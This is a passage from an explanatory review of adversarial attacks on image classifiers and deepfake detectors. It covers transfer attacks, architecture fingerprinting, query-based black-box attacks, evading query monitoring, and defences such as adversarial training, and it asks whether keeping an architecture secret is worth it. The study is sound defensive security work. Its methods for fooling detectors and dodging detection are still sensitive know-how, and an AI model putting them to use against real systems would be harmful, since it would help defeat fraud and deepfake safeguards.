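Oh and colleagues, who inferred the settings of digit classifiers from their outputs, also tested how much an attacker gains from knowing the target's architecture family. They used 19 public ImageNet classifiers from five families. Their method identified a classifier's family from its scores on 100 ordinary photographs with 90% accuracy, compared with 20% for guessing.

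They then crafted untargeted examples on other members of the target's family, and compared them with examples crafted on one network from each of the five families. The table shows the share of 100 photographs that the target misclassified:

| Target's family | Examples from the same family | Examples from all five families |
|---|---|---|
| SqueezeNet | 64% | 70% |
| VGG | 96% | 93% |
| VGG with batch normalisation | 95% | 93% |
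| ResNet | 87% | 75% |
| DenseNet | 90% | 80% |

On average, knowing the target's architecture family raised the misclassification rate from 82.2% to 86.2%. An attacker who had to infer the family from the target's outputs did almost as well, at 85.7%. Nearly all of the gain came from the ResNets and DenseNets. For SqueezeNet, knowing the family made the attack worse, probably because there were only two SqueezeNets, which left the attacker with a single surrogate.

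These figures include photographs that the classifiers misclassified before any attack, which made up between 28% and 38% of the total. If those photographs all stayed misclassified, the attacks fooled the target on about 80% of the rest when the attacker knew the family and 74% when they didn't. Knowing the family would then raise the success rate by six points instead of four, though both numbers are imprecise because there were so few photographs.

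### Same architecture, different data

In both experiments, the target classified photographs from ImageNet, which any attacker can download. *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* (2023) examined what happens when the attacker and the model's owner collect their data separately. DUMB stands for the three things that may differ between them: dataset source, model architecture and the balance between classes.

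The study used three tasks with two classes each: bicycles and motorbikes, cats and dogs, and men and women. For each task, the researchers collected one set of photographs through Google and another through Bing. They trained AlexNet, ResNet-18 and VGG-11 on each set with four class balances, which gave 72 models. They then tested seven attacks between every pair of models for the same task.

Attacks worked much better when the surrogate and target had the same architecture, even when one was trained on photographs from Google and the other on photographs from Bing. When the architectures differed, most attacks almost never succeeded. Only one of the seven attacks was designed for transfer, and it got the best results. It looks for changes to an image that still work when the image shifts slightly.

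The researchers also tried simple alterations, such as blurring images, adding noise and covering part of the image with a black square. Such an alteration fooled more models than a gradient-based attack did in 24% to 30% of comparisons, depending on the task. This happened mostly when the surrogate and target had different architectures. An attacker who doesn't mind a visible change may therefore not need a surrogate.

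Some of the advantage of a matching architecture in this study probably came from shared starting weights. The researchers fine-tuned existing networks instead of training new ones, so two models with the same architecture probably started from the same public weights. Fine-tuning for a simple task may leave many of those weights nearly unchanged. An attacker who steals an architecture gets this added advantage only if the owner also started from public weights and the attacker can find them.

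### Sixty detectors compared

Mamede and colleagues' comparison of 60 deepfake detectors comes closest to measuring the effect of architecture alone. Each detector had one of six architectures and was pretrained on either ImageNet or face recognition. Its training set contained swapped faces, faces with altered expressions or movements, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four.

Each of the 60 detectors served as a surrogate against the other 59, which gives 3,540 surrogate–target pairs. The attacker changed each pixel of 2,000 manipulated images by at most 8/255. An attack succeeded if the target recognised the image as fake before the change and accepted it as authentic afterwards. Unlike Oh and colleagues' figures, these success rates exclude mistakes the target was already making.

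The researchers used AutoAttack and CW-EOT. CW-EOT works on randomly rotated, shifted and noisy versions of the image, and is designed to push the surrogate's score past the decision threshold by a margin. Both attacks fooled the surrogate over 99% of the time. Against other detectors, AutoAttack succeeded 7.2% of the time on average and CW-EOT 19.5%.

To isolate the effect of architecture, Mamede and colleagues took, for example, all surrogates with ImageNet pretraining that had learned from swapped faces, and all targets with ImageNet pretraining that had learned from edited faces. This gives 36 pairs, of which 6 share an architecture and 30 don't. They calculated the difference in average success between the two groups, and then averaged the differences from 90 such comparisons. They did the same for the other factors:

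| What surrogate and target share | Added success, AutoAttack | Added success, CW-EOT |
|---|---|---|
| Exact architecture | 22.3 points | 13.5 points |
| Kind of pretraining | 9.4 points | 21.3 points |
| Training data | 3.2 points | 19.0 points |
| Only the broad family (convolutional or transformer) | 3.7 points | 7.1 points |

All eight effects were statistically significant, even after correcting for the number of tests. The ranking of the largest effects stayed the same when the researchers left out any one architecture or training set.

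Matching the architecture has a large effect relative to AutoAttack's low average success rate. Nine of the 59 possible surrogates share a given target's architecture, so the averages imply a success rate of roughly 4% without a match and 26% with one. For CW-EOT, the same calculation gives about 17% and 31%. An attacker using CW-EOT with the wrong architecture would therefore succeed less often than one with the right architecture, but not by a wide margin.

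Some of the architecture effect may again come from shared starting weights. In 40 of the 90 comparisons, the two detectors had the same architecture and the same kind of pretraining, so they started from identical weights. The other 50 would show how much a matching architecture contributes without shared weights, but Mamede and colleagues don't report the effect for them separately. Shared weights are less of a concern for the pretraining effect, because the surrogate and target had different architectures in 750 of its 870 comparisons and so could not have started from the same weights.

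Because the researchers trained each detector only once, their statistical tests account for variation among the 60 detectors but not between training runs. Many of the detectors were also weak outside the kind of manipulation they had learned. On a 0–100 scale where 50 is chance, they averaged 93 on that kind but 75 on the full mixture. A detector that only just recognises an image as fake may be unusually easy to fool.

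### Why 64.5% is an upper bound

Mamede and colleagues also report a success rate of 64.5% for an attacker who has neither the target's architecture nor its full training set. That is more than three times the average for CW-EOT, but the two figures measure different things.

For each image, they collected the examples that both attacks produced on every permitted surrogate. There were 30 surrogates and 60 examples per image if the target was trained on one kind of manipulation, and 40 surrogates and 80 examples if it was trained on all four. They tested all the examples on the target and counted the image as a success if at least one worked.

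Trying many examples raises the 64.5% figure even if each one is weak. If ten examples each had an independent 10% chance of success, at least one would work 65% of the time, but an attacker who could submit only one would succeed 10% of the time, because they wouldn't know which to choose. So 64.5% is an upper bound for an attacker with this collection of surrogates. They could approach it only by testing examples on the target until one succeeded. With a single attempt, they should expect a rate closer to the averages.

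The restrictions also allowed some similarities between surrogate and target. Both could have had the same kind of pretraining, which was the most important factor for CW-EOT. A target trained on all four kinds of manipulation could be attacked using surrogates trained on one of them.

Without restrictions, the same procedure gave 96.4%. The restrictions reduced AutoAttack's result from 91.9% to 29.7% and CW-EOT's from 90.0% to 62.6%. This fits the finding that AutoAttack depends more on a matching architecture. But the restrictions also removed between a third and a half of the surrogates, so some of the decline comes from having fewer examples to try.

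### Other comparisons of deepfake detectors

Attacks transferred far more often in a study by Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*. They tested three attacks on five detectors and allowed changes of up to 9/255. The table shows the share of attacked images that the detectors misclassified:

| Attack | Crafted on the target itself | Crafted on a different detector |
|---|---|---|
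| Several small steps | 99.6% | 89.8% |
| One large step | 71.7% | 56.5% |
| FPBA, designed to fool detectors of generated images | 85.8% | 59.9% |

The first column is a white-box attack, so the differences of 10 to 26 points reflect knowing both the target's architecture and its weights. A surrogate with the right architecture but different weights would probably fall between the two columns. If so, the architecture alone could add at most about ten points with the strongest attack.

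The 89.8% here is far higher than the 7.2% for AutoAttack in Mamede and colleagues' study, although the permitted changes were nearly the same size. Serrano and colleagues trained all five detectors on the same images, whereas most of Mamede and colleagues' pairs had different training data. Serrano and colleagues also appear to count as successes images that a detector would have misclassified without an attack.

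Serrano and colleagues repeated the tests with images from a second collection, and success fell to between 45% and 67%. They interpret this test as representing an attacker without access to the owner's data. However, the surrogates had learned from the same data as the targets, and only the attacked images came from elsewhere. Examples crafted on the target itself did no better than those from other detectors, at 65.1% and 66.7% for the strongest attack. A white-box attack should succeed almost every time on any image, so the attacker's lack of knowledge is unlikely to explain the decline.

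These studies differ on whether some kinds of architecture make better surrogates. Musso (2026) found that attacks on deepfake detectors transferred best within an architecture family, and that adversarial examples made on transformers fooled convolutional networks more often than the reverse. Mamede and colleagues found no significant difference between the two directions with either attack.

For ordinary photographs, how easily the target is fooled can matter more than whether it shares the surrogate's architecture family. In the benchmark by Wang and colleagues, all ten attacks that used a vision transformer as the surrogate fooled VGG-16, an old convolutional network, more often than PiT, another transformer. One attack succeeded on 80.3% of images against VGG-16 and 61.3% against PiT. An attacker who learned only that the target was a transformer would have gained little from choosing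 a transformer as the surrogate if the target was harder to fool.

### Why the measured gains differ

Part of the difference between Hu and colleagues' 61 points and Oh and colleagues' 4 comes from the surrogates used for comparison. The mixed set in *DeepSniffer* had no network from the target's family, whereas Oh and colleagues' always had one, so an attacker who didn't know the family still had a closely related surrogate. An attacker can easily do the same by including one popular network from each family.

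Another difference is that Hu and colleagues ran targeted attacks, while Oh and colleagues ran untargeted ones. Targeted attacks succeed less often, which leaves more room for a better surrogate to help. Wang and colleagues tested an attack that shuffles and rotates blocks of the image, using a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. It fooled VGG-16 on 96.8% of images when any wrong answer counted, but on only 27.2% when VGG-16 had to give a particular wrong answer. In Oh and colleagues' study, success rates were already high enough to limit what knowing the family could add.

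The attack method can matter more than the choice of surrogate. An attack that took ten small steps on a ResNet-50 fooled Wang and colleagues' vision transformer on only 7.5% of images. OPS, a recent method that combines many random transformations and perturbations of the image, fooled it on 90.6% with the same surrogate and the same limit on changes to the image. With OPS, a perfect copy of the transformer could therefore add at most 9.4 percentage points.

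Targeted attacks have also improved since *DeepSniffer*. L2T, which learns which transformations to apply to the image at each step, used a single ResNet-50 and made VGG-16 give the chosen answer for 80.5% of images and Swin for 84.3%. Both rates are higher than the 75.9% Hu and colleagues achieved with the extracted architecture. The targets and conditions differ, so the comparison is loose, but an attacker without the architecture would probably do much better today than the 14.6% to 25.5% Hu and colleagues measured. L2T was less successful against the plain vision transformer, at 41.5%, so a matching architecture could still help there. Wang and colleagues didn't test surrogates with the target's architecture and different weights, so their benchmark can't show how much it would help.

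Using several surrogates can partly replace knowledge of the target, though this also depends on the attacker's goal. In untargeted tests, a momentum attack on a ResNet-50 alone fooled Swin, a transformer, on 28.1% of images. Averaging four convolutional networks raised this to 65.3%. In targeted tests against Swin, averaging the same four networks worked on only 0.9% of images, while a more elaborate method that samples many variants of the surrogates reached 52.3%.

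In most experiments, the attacker's models are trained on the same data as the target, which can raise success with any architecture. Oh and colleagues trained all their networks on ImageNet, and Serrano and colleagues trained all their detectors on one collection of videos. The bank's attacker would have to train a surrogate on other people's cheques, and would probably succeed less often than these experiments suggest. It's unclear whether matching the architecture would then help more or less. In *Your Attack Is Too DUMB*, it still helped when the attacker's and target's models were trained on different photographs, but those models probably shared their starting weights.

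### Vision-language models

Much less evidence exists for models that combine images and text, such as those that answer questions about a photograph. Wang and colleagues' review describes attacks on these models but gives no success rates with and without a matching architecture. It attributes transfer between them to contrastive learning, which trains a model to represent an image and its caption by similar lists of numbers. Models trained this way develop similar representations, so a change that separates an image from its caption in one model can do the same in another. For this reason, VLATTACK, a method in the review, alters the image and the text together.

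This explanation suggests that an attacker should try to match the model's image encoder, the part that processes images, and the way it was trained. The language part may matter less for attacks that alter only the image. Mamede and colleagues cite work by Ban and Dong showing that attacks on a pretrained encoder can still work against models fine-tuned from it. If a stolen architecture revealed that a model used a particular public encoder, the attacker could download that encoder's weights and compute its gradients directly. The benefit would then come mostly from the weights, as in the membership attacks on fine-tuned image classifiers.

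### Adversarial training as a defence

Owners can use adversarial training to make transferred examples less effective. Serrano and colleagues retrained their detectors from scratch on a mixture of 80% ordinary images and 20% adversarial ones. They then tested the retrained detectors on examples crafted on the original versions. The table shows the average success of their three attacks:

| What the owner added to training | Surrogate with the same architecture | Surrogate with a different architecture | Different architecture, second image collection |
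|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 85.7% | 68.7% | 55.8% |
| One attack (several small steps), crafted on the same architecture | 20.2% | 34.2% | 59.9% |
| All three attacks, crafted on the same architecture | 1.1% | 20.1% | 60.8% |
| All three attacks, crafted on all five architectures | 5.2% | 6.2% | 57.0% |

The most varied training reduced the success rate of attacks transferred between different architectures from 68.7% to 6.2%. Ordinary performance fell only slightly, from 95.4 to 94.3 on the 0–100 scale. But on the second collection of images, the attacks' success rate rose slightly with the same training.

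After retraining, the surrogate in the first column has the target's architecture but different weights, as a surrogate built from a stolen architecture would, so the attack is no longer white-box. In the third row, this surrogate succeeded only 1.1% of the time, while surrogates with the wrong architecture succeeded 20.1% of the time. The owner had trained the detector on adversarial examples crafted with its own architecture, so it had learned to resist the kind a thief would craft. With this defence, using the stolen architecture would make an unsophisticated attack less likely to succeed. An attacker who suspected this defence could use a different surrogate or retrain the matching one in the same way.

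The 6.2% also depends on the owner having anticipated the attack, because the test examples came from the same three methods and five detectors as the training examples. When Serrano and colleagues left one method out of training and tested with it, surrogates with a different architecture succeeded about 39% to 40% of the time. That is roughly double the 20.1% in the third row, which is the right comparison because these detectors were trained only on examples from their own architecture.

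In Wang and colleagues' benchmark, adversarial training protects much better against targeted attacks than untargeted ones. An adversarially trained network misclassified at least 38% of the images under every untargeted attack. Since even the weakest attacks reached this level, the network would probably have made many of these errors without an attack. In targeted tests, where the attack has to cause a particular wrong answer, every method except OPS succeeded on 0.3% of images or fewer. OPS succeeded on 45.2%.

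An attacker who has the weights can still defeat such networks. *DASH* (Nafi, Rahaman and colleagues, 2025) combined ten existing attacks and limited the visible difference from the original image instead of the change to each pixel. Against one adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-100, this white-box attack succeeded 99.8% of the time. A thief who has only the architecture can't run it on the target.

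### Robust models as surrogates

Adversarial training protects a target, but it can also make a surrogate's adversarial examples more effective. In the experiment by Awad and colleagues, giving the surrogates adversarial training lowered the accuracy of adversarially trained targets by 35 points, to 13.2%.

Sharing a broad family had a smaller effect. Among adversarially trained networks, the targets' accuracy under attack was 9.0% when surrogate and target were both convolutional and 12.0% when both were transformers. Awad and colleagues used three convolutional networks and one transformer as surrogates, against seven convolutional targets and one transformer. If the overall average of 13.2% weights all 32 pairs equally, accuracy was about 22% for pairs from different families, so sharing a family lowered it by roughly 10 to 13 percentage points. The figure for two transformers is less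 reliable because it comes from a single pair.

These adversarially trained networks were all trained with the same method, which may have made them more alike than networks from different developers would be. The surrogates were also smaller variants than the targets, so the experiment doesn't show how much an exact match would raise transfer. An attacker could adversarially train a network with the stolen architecture and perhaps get both benefits, but the combined gain might be less than the sum of the two.

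Other ways of retraining a surrogate also improve transfer without changing its architecture. Wang and colleagues tested one that doesn't require knowing the target's architecture. It fine-tunes a ResNet-50 so that its gradients better reflect how images of each class vary. Adversarial examples from the fine-tuned network fooled a vision transformer on 75.3% of images, compared with 14.5% for a momentum attack on the ordinary ResNet-50. Against the adversarially trained network, the rates were 70.8% and 40.6%.

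## Whether keeping an architecture secret protects the model

Suppose the bank has to decide whether to pay for measures that hide its cheque reader's architecture. The argument for paying has four premises:

1. Attackers don't already know the architecture and can't easily guess it.
2. Attackers without the architecture have no other route that works about as well.
3. Knowing the architecture makes attacks considerably more successful.
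4. Hiding the architecture costs less than other measures that give similar protection.

If any premise is false for a particular model, its owner should probably spend the money elsewhere.

### Architectures that are already public

Many owners fine-tune a public network instead of designing their own. Huang, Hu and Chen (2021), in *Robustness of on-device Models*, looked for such networks inside Android apps. They downloaded 62,822 apps from Google Play, in categories related to images, and found 267 models in TensorFlow Lite, a common format for phones. Of these, 182 were identical models from a Google software framework. The researchers compared each of the other 85 with the networks on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public collection, using

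similarity = 2 × (layers that match in the same order) / (total layers in both networks)

Two 30-layer networks with 24 matching layers would score 0.8. Of the 85 models, 43 (51%) were more than 80% similar to a public network, and about half of those 43 were versions of MobileNet, which Google designed for phones. The paper's introduction gives 61%, but the detailed count supports 51%.

*Smart at what cost?* (2021) found much less reuse in mobile apps. Excluding duplicates, only 9% of models shared at least 20% of their weights with another model. But this test counted only layers with identical weights, so it would miss a public network that had been fine-tuned in every layer. It also compared the apps' models with one another, so it could miss a public network that only one app used.

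Fine-tuning is also common on Hugging Face, the largest public collection of models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced the recorded parents of 1.86 million models there. One IBM language model had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. All of these models are public, so they don't show how many confidential models have a public parent.

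Phone apps often expose the weights as well. According to *NeuroDeX* (2025), Sun and colleagues found that 41% of apps with machine-learning models left them unprotected, and that attackers could extract the models from 66% of the rest. In total, attackers could get the models from about 80% of the apps. Hiding the architecture separately would not protect these models, because the attacker can copy the whole file.

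The first premise is most plausible for a network that a company designed itself and runs on its own servers. The bank's cheque reader is such a network, but its architecture is so simple that an attacker could guess something close to it.

### Identifying a public network from its answers

An owner who fine-tunes a public network can keep secret which one they used, but an attacker may be able to find out by querying the model. *Teacher Model Fingerprinting Attacks Against Transfer Learning* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2021) describes a method that starts with a list of candidate networks and some ordinary photographs. For each candidate, the attacker creates a second image to match each photograph. This image may look like noise, but the candidate's layers compute almost the same features from it as from the photograph.

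The attacker then sends both images to the target. They will usually get the same label if the owner built the target on that candidate, and less often if the owner used a different network. The attacker picks the candidate with the most matching labels.

Chen, Shen and colleagues tested 126 targets and seven candidates, including two versions of AlexNet trained by different organisations. When the owner had frozen the public layers, the attack identified the right candidate every time, even though the target returned only its most likely label. Fifty pairs per candidate, or 700 queries in total, were enough. The attack could tell the two AlexNets apart, so it reveals which public weights the owner used as well as the architecture.

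The attack generally became less accurate as owners fine-tuned more layers. It could also be wrong when the true network wasn't on the list. GoogLeNet wasn't, and the attack correctly returned "none of these" for only 13 of the 18 targets built on it. Models that read digits gave weaker evidence than models for more varied tasks. One digit model built on VGG-19 returned matching labels for 86% of the pairs made for AlexNet.

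Shukla, Alam and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing the Invisible*, identified architectures even when the owner had fine-tuned every layer. Their attacker first times ten requests and rules out architectures that usually run faster or slower. The attacker then sends five adversarial images and compares the target's five highest scores with those of example models, because different architectures tend to misclassify the same adversarial image in different ways. The method identified the correct architecture among 27 candidates 88.8% of the time, using fewer than 20 queries.

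This attacker needed data similar to the owner's and had to train ten models of each architecture. The researchers also ran the target on their own server, where response times were probably more consistent than on a busy commercial service. Researchers are also studying other kinds of model. *CSF* (2026), for example, tries to identify the public network behind a fine-tuned image generator from the pictures the generator produces.

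These methods can only choose from a list, so they wouldn't identify an unusual in-house design. An attacker would have to use a side channel or one of the more laborious query methods instead.

### Attacking with queries instead of a surrogate

An attacker who can query the target may not need a surrogate. In the earlier surrogate example, the target had three inputs and weights (3, −2, 1). An attacker who knows none of these weights but can see the score can query the original input, then query it again with each of its three values raised by 0.01, one at a time. The score changes by +0.03, −0.02 and +0.01. From these four queries the attacker learns the sign of every weight, which is all they need for the white-box step.

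For the cheque reader, the same procedure takes 785 queries, one for the original image and one for each pixel. For a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, it would take 150,529 queries, and the attacker would have to repeat the procedure after each step. Practical attacks therefore take shortcuts. SimBA changes one pixel or one frequency pattern at a time and keeps the change if it helps, while the Square Attack does the same with randomly placed squares. If the target returns only labels, the attacker can start from a heavily altered image that the target misclassifies, then gradually reduce the changes while the answer stays wrong.

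*How stealthy is stealthy?* (Panebianco, D'Onghia et al., 2025) reports how many queries such attacks need when the attacker knows neither the architecture nor the weights. The attacker had to make a large ResNet classify pictures of cats as dogs, and could change each pixel by up to about 25 of the 255 brightness steps. The paper's own method, ECLIPSE, uses a surrogate only to find the parts of the picture worth changing. It took a median of 8,125 queries with the surrogate and 9,880 without it.

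The surrogate, a DenseNet, came from a different architecture family from the target and still saved 18% of the queries. The experiment didn't include a surrogate with the target's architecture, which might have saved more. The attack also worked without any surrogate, so leaking the architecture could only have reduced the number of queries it needed.

Owners can limit how many queries each customer sends. At 100 queries a day, one account would need 82 days to send the attack's 8,125 queries, but 100 accounts could send them in a day. Panebianco and colleagues accept that an attacker would need several accounts and a plan for spreading the requests, but they don't think this makes the attack much less feasible. The queries may also cost little. In 2018, Wang and Gong paid Amazon two cents for 200 queries to a much simpler model. At that price, the whole attack would cost about 81 cents.

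Detection has similar weaknesses. An owner can store recent queries and look for long runs of nearly identical images, but Panebianco and colleagues note that the OARS method can evade such defences. A sudden burst of queries might still raise an alarm. An owner can also inspect each image for traces of tampering. A detector based on frequency patterns caught 91% of the Square Attack's images but did no better than chance against ECLIPSE.

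The second premise is therefore false for many services that anyone can query. It is more plausible when each attempt is expensive or easy to notice. If the only way to test a cheque is to deposit it, the attacker can't make thousands of attempts, so a better surrogate would help more.

### How much attackers gain

Support for the third premise varies by attack. For adversarial examples, the gain from knowing the architecture was 33 points over using other ResNets in *DeepSniffer* and 14 to 22 points in Mamede and colleagues' study. For LiRA, it was about one point between ResNets, but far more when the target was a fine-tuned public network. Attacks that need the target's weights, such as Wang and Gong's, can't work with the architecture alone.

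Huang, Hu and Chen also attacked ten of the Android models, all fine-tuned from versions of MobileNet. They used 11 attack methods and ten images per model. Adversarial examples succeeded 23% of the time when made on the public network that the model was fine-tuned from, compared with 7% when made on a randomly chosen public network.

This gain of 16 points probably comes largely from the public weights. The attacker's surrogate had a layout similar to the target's in all ten cases, but average success ranged from 4% to 57%. It was highest for the two models whose weights were over 95% identical to the public network's, and the correlation between the share of identical weights and attack success was 0.93. However, the models also had different tasks, from spotting rotten fruit to recognising skin cancers, and ten images per model is a small sample.

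The third premise is therefore strongest when knowing the architecture lets the attacker identify which public weights to download. But the first premise is weakest in that case, because the architecture is already public and the attacker only has to pick it from a list.

### Kerckhoffs's principle

In 1883 the cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should remain secure even if the enemy learned how it worked, as long as the key stayed secret. A key is short, and users can replace it within minutes. Many people have to know the design, however, and replacing it is slow and expensive.

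A network's architecture resembles the design of a cipher, because everyone who works on the network knows it, the hardware may leak it, and changing it means training a new network. A good cipher keeps messages secret from anyone who lacks the key, even if they know its design. Keeping a network's weights secret gives much less protection, because someone who knows the architecture but not the weights can train another network and use it to fool the original. To meet Kerckhoffs's standard, a network would have to resist attacks by people who know its design, and adversarial training and differential privacy achieve this only in part.

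Defenders of obscurity reply that secrecy can be useful without being essential, because it makes attacks harder. In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) agree that security shouldn't rest on obscurity alone, but observe that adversarial attacks become more effective as the attacker learns more. On this view, the owner should defend the network as if its architecture were public, but still keep the architecture secret.

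Keeping an architecture secret is good advice if it takes little effort. Leaving the architecture out of the documentation takes almost none, but stopping a determined attacker from extracting it takes more and may fail. *SoK* (Huang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a review of attacks on phone models, describes a tool called ModelObfuscator that renames a network's layers, hides their parameters and adds superfluous layers and connections. Later work by the same lead researcher found that the tool was still vulnerable.

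Public networks are especially hard to disguise. Some systems keep part of a language model in a protected area of the processor and scramble the weights left outside. An attack called ArrowMatch recovers the private weights by comparing the directions of the scrambled weights with the directions of weights in public models.

Other forms of protection have drawbacks too. Among the CIFAR-10 classifiers that Fenaux and colleagues tested, those without a defence against adversarial examples were 94.0% accurate on ordinary images, and those with one were 87.7% accurate. These were different models from different developers, so the defence may not account for the whole difference. A bank might well prefer secrecy to misreading several more cheques in every hundred, but secrecy only makes it harder for an attacker to build a good surrogate, while a defended network resists many adversarial examples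 even when the surrogate is good.

Research on phone models has focused more on preventing theft than on making the models robust. *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (Tsiatsikas, Fakis and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 71 papers. About half of the defences protected the owner's intellectual property. None of the defences addressed adversarial attacks, although roughly a third of the papers on attacks were about them.

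### Hiding whether a model has a defence

Fenaux and colleagues measured how much an owner gains by hiding whether a model has been defended against adversarial examples, which is a different secret from its architecture. They ran nine attacks, using 18 models as surrogates and 163 others as targets. The attacks generally worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both undefended.

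The table shows the share of ImageNet photographs that the targets misclassified under an attack called VNI-FGSM. Without any attack, the ordinary targets misclassified 24.2% and the defended ones 28.3%:

| Attacker's surrogate | Ordinary target | Defended target |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| Defended | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the owner announces their choice, the attacker will match it. The owner's best option is then a defended model, and the attacker achieves 36.41%. If the owner keeps the choice secret, they can do slightly better by deploying an ordinary model some of the time. Let q be the probability of an ordinary model. The owner wants both of the attacker's options to be equally good, so that guessing doesn't help:

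58.16q + 30.01(1 − q) = 34.84q + 36.41(1 − q)

This gives q ≈ 0.215. The attacker then achieves 36.07% with either surrogate, so secrecy has saved the owner 0.34 percentage points.

The benefit of secrecy was small throughout. Fenaux and colleagues repeated the calculation for each of the nine attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Disclosure hurt the owner in 11 of the 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also choose the best attack, disclosure did not hurt the owner on CIFAR-10 and hurt the owner by 0.18 points on ImageNet.

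These figures assume that the attacker reasons as carefully as the owner. An attacker who wrongly expected an ordinary model would achieve 30.01% against a defended one instead of 36.41%, so secrecy protects the model more against attackers who guess badly. It gives no protection if the owner always deploys a defended model and attackers expect that.

An owner with several good designs could choose one at random, and an attacker would then have to guess which one it was or combine several surrogates. The benefit would depend on how much worse the attack works after a wrong guess. An owner who always picks the most popular design for the task gains little by keeping it secret.

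### Disclosure to auditors and researchers

Details that help attackers also help auditors, who test a model for its owner or the public. Fenaux and colleagues found that earlier evaluations had underestimated transfer attacks because they used only undefended surrogates. Against defended CIFAR-10 models, the best attack raised the error rate by 4.6 points with an undefended surrogate and by 17.2 points with a defended one. An auditor who didn't know about the defence could also test with only undefended surrogates and judge the model safer than it was.

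A similar argument applies to privacy. Tsiolakis, Perifanis and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Defense Potential of Machine Unlearning against Membership Inference Attacks*, note that shadow models imitate a target model more accurately when they share its architecture. An auditor who knows the architecture can therefore estimate more reliably how much the model reveals about its training records.

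Chen, Shen and colleagues add that knowing where a model came from can help to trace problems. If the publisher of a public network has planted a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), models built on that network may inherit it. Investigators with a list of those models would know which ones to check. The creator of a public network might also want to know whether someone has used it for a forbidden purpose, such as recognising weapons.

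An owner can get most of these benefits by giving the architecture to auditors under a confidentiality agreement instead of publishing it. This slightly increases the risk of a leak, but for many models a leak would give attackers little they couldn't get by other means.

### Attacks on real products

Huang, Zheng and colleagues describe Smart App Attack, which worked on 38 of 53 real Android apps with fine-tuned models. The attack identified the public network each model was fine-tuned from and used it to craft adversarial examples. The attacker didn't have to steal a secret architecture, because the public network provided both the layout and most of the weights.

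Researchers carried out these attacks as demonstrations. Huang, Zheng and colleagues reviewed academic papers rather than police records or companies' incident reports, so their review can't show whether a criminal has ever begun an attack by stealing an architecture. A company that was attacked might not know how the attacker had prepared, and might not publish what it did know.

According to the review, access to a model also doesn't make the model easy to exploit. A phone's owner usually decides what to photograph, so an attacker with a perfect adversarial image still has to get it in front of the owner's camera. The bank is more exposed because customers write the cheques that its model reads.

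### What an owner can change after a leak

Once an architecture has leaked, the owner can't make it secret again, but they can change other things that attackers rely on:

| What the owner changes | What this hinders | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Attacks with surrogates or shadow models that copy the old layout | The same attacks with a less suitable layout, or a second leak |
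| Weights, by retraining in the same way | Attacks that use stolen weights | Transfer attacks and membership inference with newly trained models |
| Training data | Inference about the removed records | Inference about the other records, and adversarial examples |
| Output detail | Attacks that need scores | Transfer attacks, and slower attacks that use only labels |

Replacing the architecture is expensive because the owner has to train a new network, and it achieves little if the side channel is still open. An owner who fine-tuned a public network could start again from a different one, which would also change most of the weights. Huang, Hu and Chen recommend changing both the structure and the parameters of a public network as much as possible.

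Retraining the architecture from a new random start doesn't help much against an attacker who has only the architecture, because their surrogate never had the target's weights. Retraining it to resist adversarial examples can help far more. In Fenaux and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, the VNI-FGSM attack made ordinary targets misclassify 85.6% of images and defended targets 29.5%, although the surrogate matched the owner's choice in both cases. This 56-point difference is larger than most measured gains from knowing an architecture.

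An owner worried about particular training records can retrain the model without them or use machine unlearning, which adjusts a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen them. Tsiolakis and colleagues tested three unlearning methods as a defence against membership inference. SFTC made the chosen records harder to detect but could make the remaining ones easier to detect. SCRUB had less effect on the remaining records. The results depended heavily on the learning rate.

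Unlearning can also create a new risk. Tsiolakis and colleagues cite an attack that compares a model's answers before and after unlearning to work out which records the owner removed. If the bank unlearned one customer's cheques, someone who had saved the old answers might be able to tell whose cheques they were.

The quickest change is to return less detailed output, because this requires no training. If the bank returned only the most likely digit, neither ECLIPSE nor Shukla and colleagues' identification method would work in its present form. Chen, Shen and colleagues' method would still work, since it needs only labels. Customers would also lose the scores, which they may need to decide which cheques a person should check. Returning less precise numbers instead may not be enough, because rounded weights still let attackers estimate λ well enough to use it.
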